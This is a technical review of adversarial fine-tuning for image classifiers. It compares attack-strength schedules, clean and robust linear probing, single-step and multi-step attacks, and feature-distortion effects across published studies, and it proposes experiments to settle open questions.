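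A gradual rise in attack strength works even without a clean phase. Raising the perturbation budget linearly over the whole run gave 82.3% clean accuracy and 40.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, close to the default schedule's results. On this dataset, starting the rise at epoch 5 and finishing at epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy at 4/255 than the default, but 3.6 points less clean accuracy. Finishing the rise later leaves fewer epochs at full strength and lowers robust accuracy.

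The same trade-off limits an automatic version of the schedule. This version starts raising the attack strength once validation accuracy levels off and continues until the last epoch. With the Swin and the ConvNeXt on three datasets, it kept nearly all the clean accuracy but lost 2 to 7 points of robust accuracy compared with the default schedule.

### How strong the fixed-strength baseline is

Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for clean accuracy under fixed-strength training only, then reused those settings for the schedule. This may have favoured the baseline less than it appears to, because the search allowed 30 minutes per configuration, while a full run took between 15 minutes and an hour, and its algorithm stopped weak runs early. Such a search has little basis for telling good settings from bad ones when a model stays near chance for the first 10 to 30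 epochs.

Other studies suggest that fixed-strength training can do better than it did for Ngnawé and colleagues. In the *TWINS* experiments, a standard ResNet-50 trained on Caltech256 at a fixed 8/255 reached 64.66% clean and 39.86% robust accuracy. The corresponding run by Ngnawé and colleagues reached 53.59% and 26.78%, and their scheduled ResNet-50 reached only 34.74% robust accuracy even at 4/255. The 60 epochs of the *TWINS* run may explain some of the gap, as may differences in pretrained weights or data splits. In the benchmark of 40 backbones, a standard ConvNeXt-base trained with TRADES averaged 66% over six small datasets, including the aircraft dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the total failure of fixed-strength training on that dataset. The clean-image loss in TRADES may provide some of the same benefit as the schedule.

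The size of the schedule's advantage is uncertain. Part of it may arise because the schedule works at learning rates that would ruin a fixed-strength run, which is still useful to anyone who can't run a long learning-rate search.

### Compared with robust backbones

Scheduling removes most of the clean-accuracy advantage of a robust backbone, but much less of the robust-accuracy advantage. These are the results on the aircraft at 4/255, with clean accuracy first:

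| Architecture | Standard, fixed | Standard, scheduled | Robust, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.6 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 |
| ViT | 6.4 / 2.8 | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 43.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 / 2.9 | 53.1 / 11.1 | 63.1 / 41.8 |

The standard Swin trained with the schedule matches the robust one on clean images but falls 24.5 points behind under attack. For the other three architectures, the robust-accuracy gap is between 24 and 31 points.

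Robust backbones don't need the schedule in the same way. On the aircraft dataset at 4/255, the schedule raised their clean accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points but lowered their robust accuracy by 5.6 to 12.3 points. The paper's summary that expected robustness still improves is too broad, because the robust ConvNeXt's expected robustness on the same dataset fell from 62.22% to 57.07% at 8/255. A robust backbone can lose its initial robustness during a clean phase, as happened with clean fine-tuning in Hua and colleagues' experiments.

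On the cars, however, the best model at 4/255 started from a standard backbone, a CLIP ConvNeXt, and was trained with the schedule. It reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy, while the best robust backbone, a ConvNeXt trained at fixed attack strength, reached 86.1% and 68.4%. CLIP's far larger pretraining set may account for some of that lead, and no public robust backbone in these experiments had comparable pretraining.

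## Standard probe or robust probe: gains and costs

The first stage, linear probing, can train the head on clean images or on attacked ones. With a Swin Transformer on Caltech256, training takes 0.71 hours on clean images and 11.98 hours on attacked ones. Hua and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depends on the attacks, using the same robust Swin backbone as in their main experiments.

### How much a clean probe delivers

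Standard probing and logistic regression both train a linear head on clean features, without attacks. Logistic regression does this with a ready-made solver. On Stanford Dogs, both heads gave more robustness after adversarial fine-tuning than a random head did. The robust probe gave the most robustness and took the longest to train.

Before that fine-tuning, the three heads had almost the same clean accuracy on the dogs. Hua and colleagues report 92.08% for logistic regression, 92.75% for the standard probe and 91.55% for the robust probe. All three start more than 25 points above the 65.85% that end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning finally reaches. But the backbone had already learned these breeds in pretraining, so the dogs are a poor dataset for comparing the heads.

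Caltech256 and CIFAR-10 are more informative. The table gives results after adversarial full fine-tuning, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The last column shows how much of the robust probe's gain over a random head the standard probe also achieves.

| | Random head | Standard probe first | Robust probe first | Standard probe's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, clean | 77.35 | 83.23 | 83.78 | 91% |
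| Caltech256, PGD | 49.13 | 52.85 | 55.42 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.02 | 93.34 | 94.18 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 59.12 | 59.34 | 60.85 | 13% |

On Caltech256, the standard probe achieves 5.88 points of the robust probe's 6.43-point gain in clean accuracy and 3.72 points of its 6.29-point gain in robust accuracy. Using attacks in the first stage therefore adds only 0.55 points of clean accuracy but 2.57 points of robust accuracy, about two fifths of the robust gain.

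On CIFAR-10, the standard probe adds only 0.22 points of robust accuracy, or 22 of the 10,000 test images, though there was not much to gain. A difference this small needs repeated runs and significance tests. Xu and colleagues ran each of their experiments three times and applied t-tests.

The shares also change with the second-stage method. These are the PGD accuracies for the three methods that leave most of the backbone frozen, in the order random head, standard probe, robust probe:

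| Second stage | Caltech256 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 50.25 / 51.47 / 54.50 | 56.88 / 58.17 / 58.62 |
| Bias tuning | 52.43 / 52.93 / 54.49 | 56.94 / 58.12 / 58.39 |
| Adapters | 52.73 / 53.01 / 54.32 | 55.70 / 55.19 / 55.69 |

The standard probe achieves only 18% to 29% of the robust probe's gain on Caltech256, but on CIFAR-10 it achieves 74% with LoRA and 81% with bias tuning. Neither probe helps with adapters on CIFAR-10. On Caltech256, clean accuracy was about one point higher with the standard probe than with the robust one for all three methods.

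Hua and colleagues report that using the standard probe instead of the robust one lowers robust accuracy by an average of 2.48 points over three datasets. They print results for only two of them, where the loss averages 2.0 points for full fine-tuning and 1.4 across all four methods. The third is presumably Stanford Dogs.

### How the second stage changes each head

The robust accuracy gap between the two probes is much larger before adversarial full fine-tuning than after it. On Caltech256, the standard probe has 47.10% robust accuracy before fine-tuning and the robust probe has 54.47%. Fine-tuning reduces this gap from 7.4 points to 2.6. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrinks from 15.4 points to 1.5. Fine-tuning continues to train the head, so it can correct a head that relies on features an attacker can easily change. CIFAR-10 has far more images per class from which to learn that correction.

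On Caltech256, a standard probe followed by adversarial full fine-tuning reaches 52.85% robust accuracy, which is less than the robust probe reaches on its own, though clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher. Someone who can do only one adversarial training run on a dataset like this, and who cares mainly about robustness, would do better to train only the head on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the same choice would lower robust accuracy by 22 points.

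### Learning rates, epochs and a fair control

The runs differed in training length and hyperparameter search as well as in the starting head. Each stage runs for the full number of epochs, so probing first doubles the total, to 80 on Caltech256 and 40 on CIFAR-10. For full fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (four of each) from a random head and 24 from a probed head. They also ran a separate search for the probe.

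The extra epochs can't explain the standard probe's gain on Caltech256, at least not through extra adversarial training, because its first stage contains no attacks. Nor do they separate the two probes. The supplement describes the cheaper head as having the same search and epochs as the robust one, with attacks as the only difference. (It names the random head at that point, apparently by mistake for the standard probe.)

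The learning rate is a more serious problem, because the random head had to train at a rate suited to the backbone. An experiment in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) gives an idea of how much this can matter. It adversarially fine-tuned a small standard backbone, a ResNet-18 pretrained without labels, on a ten-class dataset called STL-10:

| Backbone learning rate | Classifier learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
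|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 45.56 | 42.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 77.76 | 75.70 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 77.84 | 75.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 56.09 | 54.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 24.51 | 22.05 |

Raising only the classifier's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 added 32 points of clean accuracy without a probing stage. The robust accuracies are not comparable with those above, because the attacks were universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image and are much weaker than PGD. A robust backbone may also respond differently. Still, a new head can perform far below its potential when its learning rate is too low.

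A fair control would therefore train a randomly initialized head and the backbone together, with a high learning rate for the head and a low one for the backbone. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) calls this common practice in transfer learning. The search for the head's rate could start in the range that worked for probing, 0.05 to 1, with the backbone's rate near 0.0001. The control should also get as many epochs as the two-stage run and be repeated with several random seeds. If it matched the standard probe, the separate clean stage would be unnecessary. If the robust probe still did better, training the head on attacks while the backbone is frozen would be providing a benefit that a higher learning rate for the head doesn't.

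The search needs care because Xu and colleagues found adversarial fine-tuning of robust backbones very sensitive to the learning rate, and four values is a coarse grid. Mendes, Romano and Garlan tested 19,208 configurations in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) and found that standard and adversarial training phases need different settings. Tuning the phases separately cut the error by up to 80% on clean inputs and up to 43% on attacked ones. They also found that results from attacks that need little compute are good predictors of results from attacks that need more, which would make a wider search practical.

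Even a perfect control would leave some ambiguity, because probing may help partly by allowing a lower learning rate. When Hua and colleagues trained adapters on the dog dataset, the run with a random head overfitted. The probed head allowed a lower rate, and the loss then kept falling without overfitting.

### Why freezing the backbone saves so little

Zhao and Bagchi timed 40 epochs of each kind of training on Caltech256, using a Swin Transformer and one A100 GPU. Standard probing took less than a third as long as ordinary full fine-tuning. Robust probing with seven-step PGD took 11.98 hours, only 11% less than the 13.50 hours for adversarial full fine-tuning.

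A rough count of the computation explains the difference. If one forward pass through the backbone takes one unit, the backward pass takes about two more, one for the gradients of the layers' inputs and one for the gradients of their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning needs the forward pass and both sets of gradients, while standard probing needs only the forward pass, since the head's own computation is negligible.

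Each PGD step needs a forward pass and gradients back to the input pixels, but no weight gradients. That makes two units per step, or 14 for seven steps, whether or not the backbone is frozen. Freezing it only removes two units from the training step that follows the attack.

| Training | Units per batch | Measured minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probing | 1 | 43 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 3 | 136 |
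| Robust probing, one-step attack | 3 | 140 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning, one-step attack | 5 | 231 |
| Robust probing, seven-step PGD | 15 | 719 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning, seven-step PGD | 17 | 810 |

The count fits well, since every row works out to 43 to 48 minutes per unit. Freezing the backbone saves a little over 90 minutes in each pair, which is most of the time ordinary fine-tuning takes but a small part of the time for PGD training.

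A standard probe followed by adversarial full fine-tuning takes 14.21 hours in total, 5% more than starting from a random head. With a robust probe, the total is 25.48 hours, 89% more than starting from a random head. On Caltech256, the standard probe achieves most of the robust probe's clean accuracy gain and over half of its robust accuracy gain.

Standard probing can take even less compute. A frozen backbone always gives the same features for the same image, so one pass over the training set is enough. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses this shortcut, training the head on stored features. Storing 1,024 features for each of Caltech256's 14,649 training images would take about 60 megabytes, and the single pass would take roughly a minute on Zhao and Bagchi's hardware. The shortcut rules out random cropping, which produces a new image each epoch. It also doesn't work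 for robust probing, because the worst perturbation depends on the current head, which changes after every batch.

### Single-step attacks in each stage

The other way to save time is to replace seven-step PGD with single-step FGSM. Training from scratch with FGSM often ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the model becomes robust to the one-step attack but suddenly loses almost all its robustness to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi reproduced this overfitting with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Caltech256 at 8/255.

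With robust backbones, they saw no such collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. Full fine-tuning on Caltech256 began to overfit at 12/255, while linear probing remained stable even at 32/255. They suggest that frozen features keep the model away from the degenerate solution. FGSM and PGD also produce similar perturbations at small budgets. On Caltech256, a probe trained with FGSM was less robust to PGD than one trained with PGD, by 0.1 points at 4/255 and 1.1 points at 8/255.

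They then tried both attacks in both stages, on Stanford Dogs only. Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at the training budget. The last row is their FGSM-trained probe with no second stage.

| First stage, second stage | 4/255 | 8/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, PGD | 89.39 / 64.64 | 86.15 / 36.56 | 749 |
| PGD, FGSM | 89.32 / 64.63 | 87.06 / 35.47 | 465 |
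| FGSM, PGD | 90.02 / 65.73 | 86.38 / 37.35 | 466 |
| FGSM, FGSM | 89.50 / 64.56 | 88.11 / 35.34 | 182 |
| FGSM, none | 91.71 / 68.99 | 89.11 / 33.37 | 69 |

Using FGSM in both stages lowered robust accuracy by 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255, but took about a quarter of the time. Clean accuracy rose slightly at the smaller budget and by two points at the larger one. Both stages together took less than half the 397 minutes that a single run of adversarial full fine-tuning with PGD takes on this dataset.

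Using FGSM in the first stage and PGD in the second gave the highest robust accuracy of the four combinations at both budgets. Its margins over using PGD in both stages were 1.1 and 0.8 points, small enough to be chance, and a weaker attack seems unlikely to train a better head. The safer conclusion is that the first stage doesn't need PGD.

At 4/255, the FGSM probe alone beat every two-stage combination on both measures and took less than a tenth as long as the full PGD recipe, but the backbone had already been trained on the breeds tested. At 8/255, the second stage added two to four points of robust accuracy. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 dog images, and the FGSM and PGD probes were again close, at 54.3% and 52.8% for 4/255 and 25.2% and 26.3% for 8/255. They report no AutoAttack results for the two-stage models.

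On Caltech256, using attacks in the first stage adds more than 11 hours with PGD but about 97 minutes with FGSM. That could make the robust probe worth the extra time if the FGSM head keeps most of the 2.6-point gain in robust accuracy over the standard probe. Nobody has yet compared the standard and FGSM probes directly. If Ngnawé and colleagues are right that robust probing doesn't give a standard backbone a good starting head, the time saved is useful only with a robust backbone.

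## Does a probed head protect a standard backbone under attack?

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a probed head protects a standard backbone under attack. A direct test would train a head on a frozen standard image backbone, adversarially fine-tune the whole network from that head, and compare the result with end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning. The view that robust probing gives a standard backbone a poor starting head is based on experiments that stopped after probing.

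### The missing comparison

The main studies of adversarial fine-tuning ran these combinations:

| Study | Backbones | Probe alone | End-to-end | Probe, then adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Robust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hua and colleagues | Standard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhao and Bagchi | Robust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | 35 standard, 5 robust | Yes | Yes | No |
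| Ngnawé and colleagues | 6 standard, 4 robust | No | Yes | No |

The probe-then-tune baseline in *BIRD* (2025), a study of robust transfer learning, also starts from a robust model. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) compares probing, full fine-tuning, and probing followed by full fine-tuning. With a model robustly pretrained on CIFAR-100, the sequence had about the same clean and robust accuracy as full fine-tuning alone, so probing first doesn't always help, even with a robust backbone.

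Ngnawé and colleagues write that robust probing fails dramatically on a standard backbone and so "does not provide a good initialization". They attribute this argument to Hua and colleagues, who conclude more narrowly that training only a few weights can't make a standard backbone robust enough. Neither group tested adversarial fine-tuning of a standard backbone after robust probing.

The inference is weak because a starting head only has to be better than a random one, which is at chance even on clean images. The robust probes on the standard ViT and Swin are useless under attack, but they have learned a good deal about the new classes. On Caltech256, where guessing would give 0.4%, the ViT probe had 0.50% accuracy under attack and 53.80% on clean images. That clean accuracy is slightly higher than the 52.82% that end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning reached with the same backbone. The Swin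 probe classified 25.92% of the clean images correctly.

### Experiments that come close

CLIP provides a partial test because it combines a standard backbone with a head that isn't random. Its text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and comparing an image's features with those vectors gives the class scores, so the vectors act as a classification head that is already good on clean images. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, describe the usual method for making CLIP robust, TeCoA, which adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder against these fixed vectors.

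*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) gives results for CLIP models fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet and tested on other datasets. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Test set | Original CLIP | TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | TeCoA, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08 / 0.00 | 64.64 / 7.72 | 65.15 / 11.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.16 / 0.00 | 35.94 / 6.39 | 36.30 / 9.39 |
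| STL-10 | 96.41 / 0.04 | 87.40 / 24.10 | 81.69 / 31.91 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 20 points, even with the weaker training attack. A good head evidently didn't stop the backbone from losing features that were useful beyond the training data. Some of that loss was avoidable, because a variant called PMG, which penalises outputs that differ from the original CLIP's, reached 71.45% clean and 15.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained at 4/255.

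A random head might have done even more damage, but these experiments don't include one. The text vectors also stay frozen, so the backbone makes all the adjustments, whereas a probed head would keep learning in the second stage. The test sets measure what the backbone retains for other tasks, not its performance on the task it was trained for.

Other recent work on standard backbones also protects the features with a penalty. Xing and colleagues penalise changes in the features of attacked images and find that this helps clean accuracy. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses a loss that keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between clean ones. It reports that an earlier method, Gen-AF, raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Lei and colleagues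 don't train the head first, so their results give no evidence about probing.

The closest comparison of starting heads comes from text classification. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a standard language model, on clean text and then attacked it with word-swapping methods such as TextFooler and TextBugger. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, and AG News is a set of news stories sorted into four topics. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over three runs.

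| Starting head | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two layers | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 61.8 |
| Random, one layer | 37.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 65.2 |
| Probed, one layer | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 67.2 |

The probed head does much better than RoBERTa's usual two-layer random head, but it beats a one-layer random head by only 0.7 points on average, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement came from removing a large random layer, and fitting the remaining layer in advance added little.

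Raman and colleagues also tried adversarial training, using one-step perturbations of the word vectors, with either a new random head or the model's pretrained head for filling in missing words. Under TextFooler, the pretrained head scored 52.2% on BoolQ and the random head 39.0%. But the version with the pretrained head also averaged its answers over four prompts, and it already led by 14.7 points without adversarial training. The AG News results are more encouraging, since adversarial training added 11.2 points with the pretrained head and 4.8 with the random one. Raman and colleagues did not combine a probed head with adversarial training.

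For images, the best hint that the head matters on a standard backbone comes from the ResNet-18 experiment on STL-10, where a higher learning rate for the random head added 32 points of clean accuracy. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also gave the head its own learning rate, which might be one reason its standard backbones did so well at a fixed attack strength. A head that learns quickly may give the backbone much of the protection that a probed head would.

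### Why a probed head could make the first updates larger

The theory of feature distortion suggests that a probed head would help a standard backbone less under attack than on clean images. This is an inference from the theory, and no published measurements seem to have tested it.

The gradient at the features is $W^\top(p - y)$, the head's weights times the prediction error. On clean images, standard probing reduces the error enough to outweigh the growth in the head's weights. On a standard backbone, however, an attack can push almost any image across a class boundary. The network then gives some wrong class $j$ a probability near 1, and the gradient is close to $w_j - w_y$, the difference between two rows of the head. Probing has made those rows long to separate the classes, so the weights and the error are both large. A random head with small weights gives every class a similar probability,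 so its gradient is only about as long as one short row.

The earlier example can show the sizes involved, with one feature $z$ at −1 for clean cats and +1 for clean dogs, and an attack that can move it by 3. Let the score be $vz$, where $v$ is the head's only weight and a positive score means dog. For a dog, the size of the gradient at the feature is

$$|v|\,q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{vz}}$$

where $q$ is the probability of the wrong class. If $v$ is positive, the attack moves a dog from 1 to −2. Suppose the random head has a weight of 0.1 and standard probing stops at a weight of 8.

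| | Random head | Standard probe | Robust probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head weight | 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong-class probability, clean dog | 0.475 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| Gradient at the feature, clean dog | 0.048 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Wrong-class probability, attacked dog | 0.550 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| Gradient at the feature, attacked dog | 0.055 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Loss, attacked dog | 0.80 | 16.0 | 0.69 |

The standard probe's gradient is about 18 times smaller than the random head's on clean images, but about 145 times larger on attacked images. The weight of 8 is arbitrary, but any weight above 0.1 gives a larger gradient under attack than the random head does.

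Robust probing shrinks the head instead. With a positive weight $v$, the attacked loss is $\log(1+e^{2v})$. With a negative weight, the attacker moves the dog to 4 and the loss is $\log(1+e^{4|v|})$. Both losses rise with $|v|$, so the best weight is zero, and the backbone receives no gradient until the head starts to grow. But real backbones have hundreds of features, and some may be hard enough to attack that a few weights stay well above zero.

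A head with small weights can still classify clean images well, because accuracy depends on which class scores highest, not by how much. This might explain why the robust probe on the standard ViT had over 50% clean accuracy but almost none under attack, though Hua and colleagues don't report the size of its weights. Such a head would probably do little harm to the backbone at the start of fine-tuning. But it would also leave errors about as large as a random head's, so it might stop protecting the backbone once its weights grew.

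On a robust backbone, the attack moves the feature by only 0.3, so an attacked dog is at 0.7. The gradient is then 0.029 for the standard probe and 0.048 for the random head. Probing first therefore reduces the initial gradient here even under attack, which is consistent with the gains from standard probing on the robust Swin.

### Reasons to doubt the prediction

Large updates from the probed head might be useful, at least if they don't ruin the features of clean images. The standard probe's gradient pushes attacked dogs toward the dog side and attacked cats toward the cat side, and a standard backbone needs this kind of change to become robust. A random head could just as easily start at −0.1, and its gradient would then push both classes the wrong way.

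The sizes in the table apply directly only to plain gradient descent. Hua and colleagues and Ngnawé and colleagues both used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by 145 would barely change the steps it takes. With a fresh optimiser, a random head and a probed head would therefore move the backbone by similar amounts at first, differing mainly in how consistently their gradients point in a useful direction.

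The theory's predictions do not always hold on clean images either. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) compares an all-zero head, a probed head and CLIP's text-based head in ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP vision transformers. The theory predicts that features change more for images like the training data than for unfamiliar ones. The study found no significant difference overall, and on DomainNet the features of unfamiliar images changed more. The theory's predictions for attacked images therefore need testing too.

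### The abrupt switch as indirect evidence

The collapse that Ngnawé and colleagues saw after 12 epochs of clean training fits the gradient argument. By then the head was good on clean images and probably confident, so the full-strength attack would have caused very large errors. The head would have been less confident after only five clean epochs, and training at 4/255 did not collapse after the switch.

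But those runs had trained the whole network on clean images, not just the head. This clean fine-tuning had raised the adversarial loss, so the backbone was probably easier to attack at the switch to adversarial fine-tuning than it had been after pretraining. Linear probing doesn't change the backbone, which is why it preserved much more robustness than clean full fine-tuning when Hua and colleagues tried both on a robust backbone.

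The optimiser may have made the collapse worse. At its usual settings, AdamW averages gradient sizes over roughly the last thousand steps but gradient directions over only about ten. If the gradients are tiny by the end of clean training and then suddenly jump, the steps can reach about 6.6 times their normal size before the longer average adjusts. A two-stage recipe that starts a new optimiser with a learning-rate warm-up would avoid this.

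Ngnawé and colleagues also tuned their learning rate for a random head, and it could be far too high for a head that already works. The collapse is a good reason to test probed heads carefully on standard backbones, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

It also suggests combining a probed head with a gradual increase in attack strength. If the feature in the example moves in proportion to the perturbation budget, an attack at a tenth of full strength moves it by 0.3. The standard probe's gradient then drops from 8.0 to 0.029, which matches the gradient for the robust backbone at full strength. The backbone could begin adapting to weak attacks while the head's errors were still small. Probing might also replace the 12 clean epochs of the usual schedule, so that the pretrained features would stay unchanged until the attacks began.

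### An experiment that would settle it

The basic experiment needs three starting heads (random, standard-probed and robustly probed), each fine-tuned both at a fixed attack strength and with a gradual schedule. The standard Swin and ConvNeXt would be good backbones because both have published results in both settings. A few runs with the robust Swin should come first, to check that the setup reproduces the known gain from probing.

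At 4/255, fixed-strength training works fairly well on Caltech256, partly on the cars dataset and hardly at all on the aircraft dataset, so these three would cover a useful range. Stanford Dogs is less suitable because its test images appear in ImageNet.

The controls proposed for robust backbones also apply here: separate learning rates for the head and the backbone, equal training time, and several random seeds. Each of the six procedures should have its own search with the same number of trials, and every trial should run to the end because models can start to learn late under fixed-strength training.

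Six procedures, three datasets, two backbones and three random seeds make 108 final runs. Ngnawé and colleagues needed between 15 minutes and an hour per run on four H100 GPUs, so these would take 27 to 108 hours. Trying 12 settings for each combination of procedure, dataset and backbone would add 432 runs. All 540 runs would take about six days to just over three weeks on one such machine, plus the time for robust probing.

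Testing with APGD would add little time, since evaluating one model at budgets from zero to 16/255 took five minutes or less. AutoAttack took at least four hours for the same range, so it would be practical only for the final models at the target budget. The comparison should use the same test images for every model to reduce the effect of chance.

Checking the gradient argument takes much less compute. Before fine-tuning starts, one could attack a single batch of images and measure, for each of the three heads, the gradient at the features and the lengths of the head's rows. If the standard probe's gradient isn't much larger than the random head's, the argument is wrong about real backbones.

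Another test divides all the weights and biases of the standard-probed head by a constant before fine-tuning. This leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the initial gradients smaller. In the example, dividing by 80 reduces the attacked gradient from 8.0 to 0.055 while keeping its direction. If the original head fails and the scaled-down head succeeds, the problem is the size of the weights rather than what the head has learned. Repeating a few runs with plain gradient descent would show how much AdamW masks the effect.

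Accuracy alone can't show whether probing protected the features. The distance measure used by Kumar and colleagues could track how much the features change after every epoch, on clean and attacked held-out images. The experiment should also record how far an attack moves the features, because that distance has to shrink for a standard backbone to become robust. To find out whether useful information has been lost, one could freeze each fine-tuned backbone and train a new linear head on a different dataset of clean images.

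If the standard-probed head beats a well-tuned random head at a fixed attack strength, and the features lose less information, Hua and colleagues' explanation for robust backbones would extend to standard ones. If all three heads fail at a fixed strength and do equally well with the schedule, Ngnawé and colleagues are right to blame early strong attacks. The head and the attack strength could also interact, with a standard-probed head doing badly at full strength but best of the three under the schedule. Neither group's experiments could have revealed this interaction, because one group varied only the head and the other only the attack.

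## How long to probe and how far features should move

Adversarial fine-tuning has to change a standard backbone's features, because a new head can't make them robust. This complicates the case for probing first, which assumes that changes to the pretrained features are damage to be limited. Hua and colleagues saw a sign of the need for change when they plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, which shows the pixels that most affect a model's answer. The gradients had a structure related to the object in the picture when the backbone was robust, but with a standard backbone, only full fine-tuning produced much of that structure.

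The gradual schedule begins with 12 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning from a random head, which Kumar and colleagues found distorts features, yet it usually gives standard backbones better results than a fixed attack strength. Ngnawé and colleagues write that strong early attacks distort features the task needs, but they report only losses and accuracies, not measurements of the features. When the Swin was fine-tuned on the cars dataset, the scheduled and fixed-strength runs had similar adversarial losses around epoch 37, but the scheduled run had a lower clean loss. The direction in which features move may therefore matter more than how far they move.

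### Feature change and robustness

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested whether limiting feature change also improves robustness and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). They used standard ResNet-50 backbones and trained only on clean images. They measured feature change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to one another. A score of 1 means the arrangement hasn't changed.

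The attack was ten-step PGD with a budget printed as 2/225, presumably a misprint for 2/255. LP-FT is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Probe alone | 91.38 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.39 | 2.31 | 0.68 |
| | LP-FT | 94.42 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet sketches | Probe alone | 89.13 | 17.68 | 1.00 |
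| | Full fine-tuning | 76.13 | 41.64 | 0.61 |
| | LP-FT | 89.85 | 19.27 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | Probe alone | 95.21 | 23.50 | 1.00 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.18 | 15.63 | 0.78 |
| | LP-FT | 96.43 | 21.35 | 0.99 |

LP-FT never had the highest robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and DomainNet, full fine-tuning changed the features most and was the most robust, though on DomainNet it lost 13 points of clean accuracy. On Living-17, full fine-tuning was the least robust. That dataset's images come from ImageNet, which the backbone was pretrained on, so the pretrained features needed little adjustment.

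LP-FT's calibration results were also mixed. On familiar Living-17 images, it had a calibration error of 2.2%, compared with 6.9% for the probe and 11.3% for full fine-tuning. On shifted images, it had the largest error, 12.6%, compared with 8.8% for the probe and 7.1% for full fine-tuning.

None of these models were trained on attacked images, so the results can't be used to rank methods for adversarial fine-tuning. But they show that small feature change is a poor measure of robustness, even when clean accuracy is good.

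### Simplicity bias and harder probes

Trivedi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can also fail through simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones. To test this, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture always determined the correct label, but birds, for example, usually came with a 2, so a network could do well in training by using the digit alone.

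Trivedi and colleagues then tested the models with randomly paired digits and pictures from another collection, STL-10. The table gives accuracy on this test.

| How often the digit matched in training | Probe alone | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

Full fine-tuning relied heavily on the digits. It scored 98% to 99% when the digits in the test matched the pictures, so an ordinary test would have hidden the problem. LP-FT mostly avoided this reliance. At 95%, changing the features after probing raised accuracy by five points over the probe alone, but at 99% and 100% it lowered accuracy slightly.

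A probed head can have the same bias. If it already gets a low loss from the digits, its errors are small, and fine-tuning gives the backbone little reason to use the pictures. Trivedi and colleagues therefore tried three ways of making the probing stage harder:

- Virtual adversarial training finds the small change to the feature vector that most alters the head's predictions, and penalises that alteration.
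- Uncertainty-driven perturbations change the feature vector to make the head as unsure as possible.
- A "soup" of heads averages the weights of several sparse heads trained together.

With mismatched digits, these probes raised accuracy after fine-tuning by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT. The gains on real datasets were smaller and less consistent. Virtual adversarial training did best on CIFAR-10, where it raised LP-FT's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1% and its accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, from 69.2% to 74.4%. The CKA score stayed at 0.78 to 0.79, so the features had changed by about as much as with ordinary LP-FT. On Living-17 and DomainNet, the same probe changed clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images by at most a little over one point.

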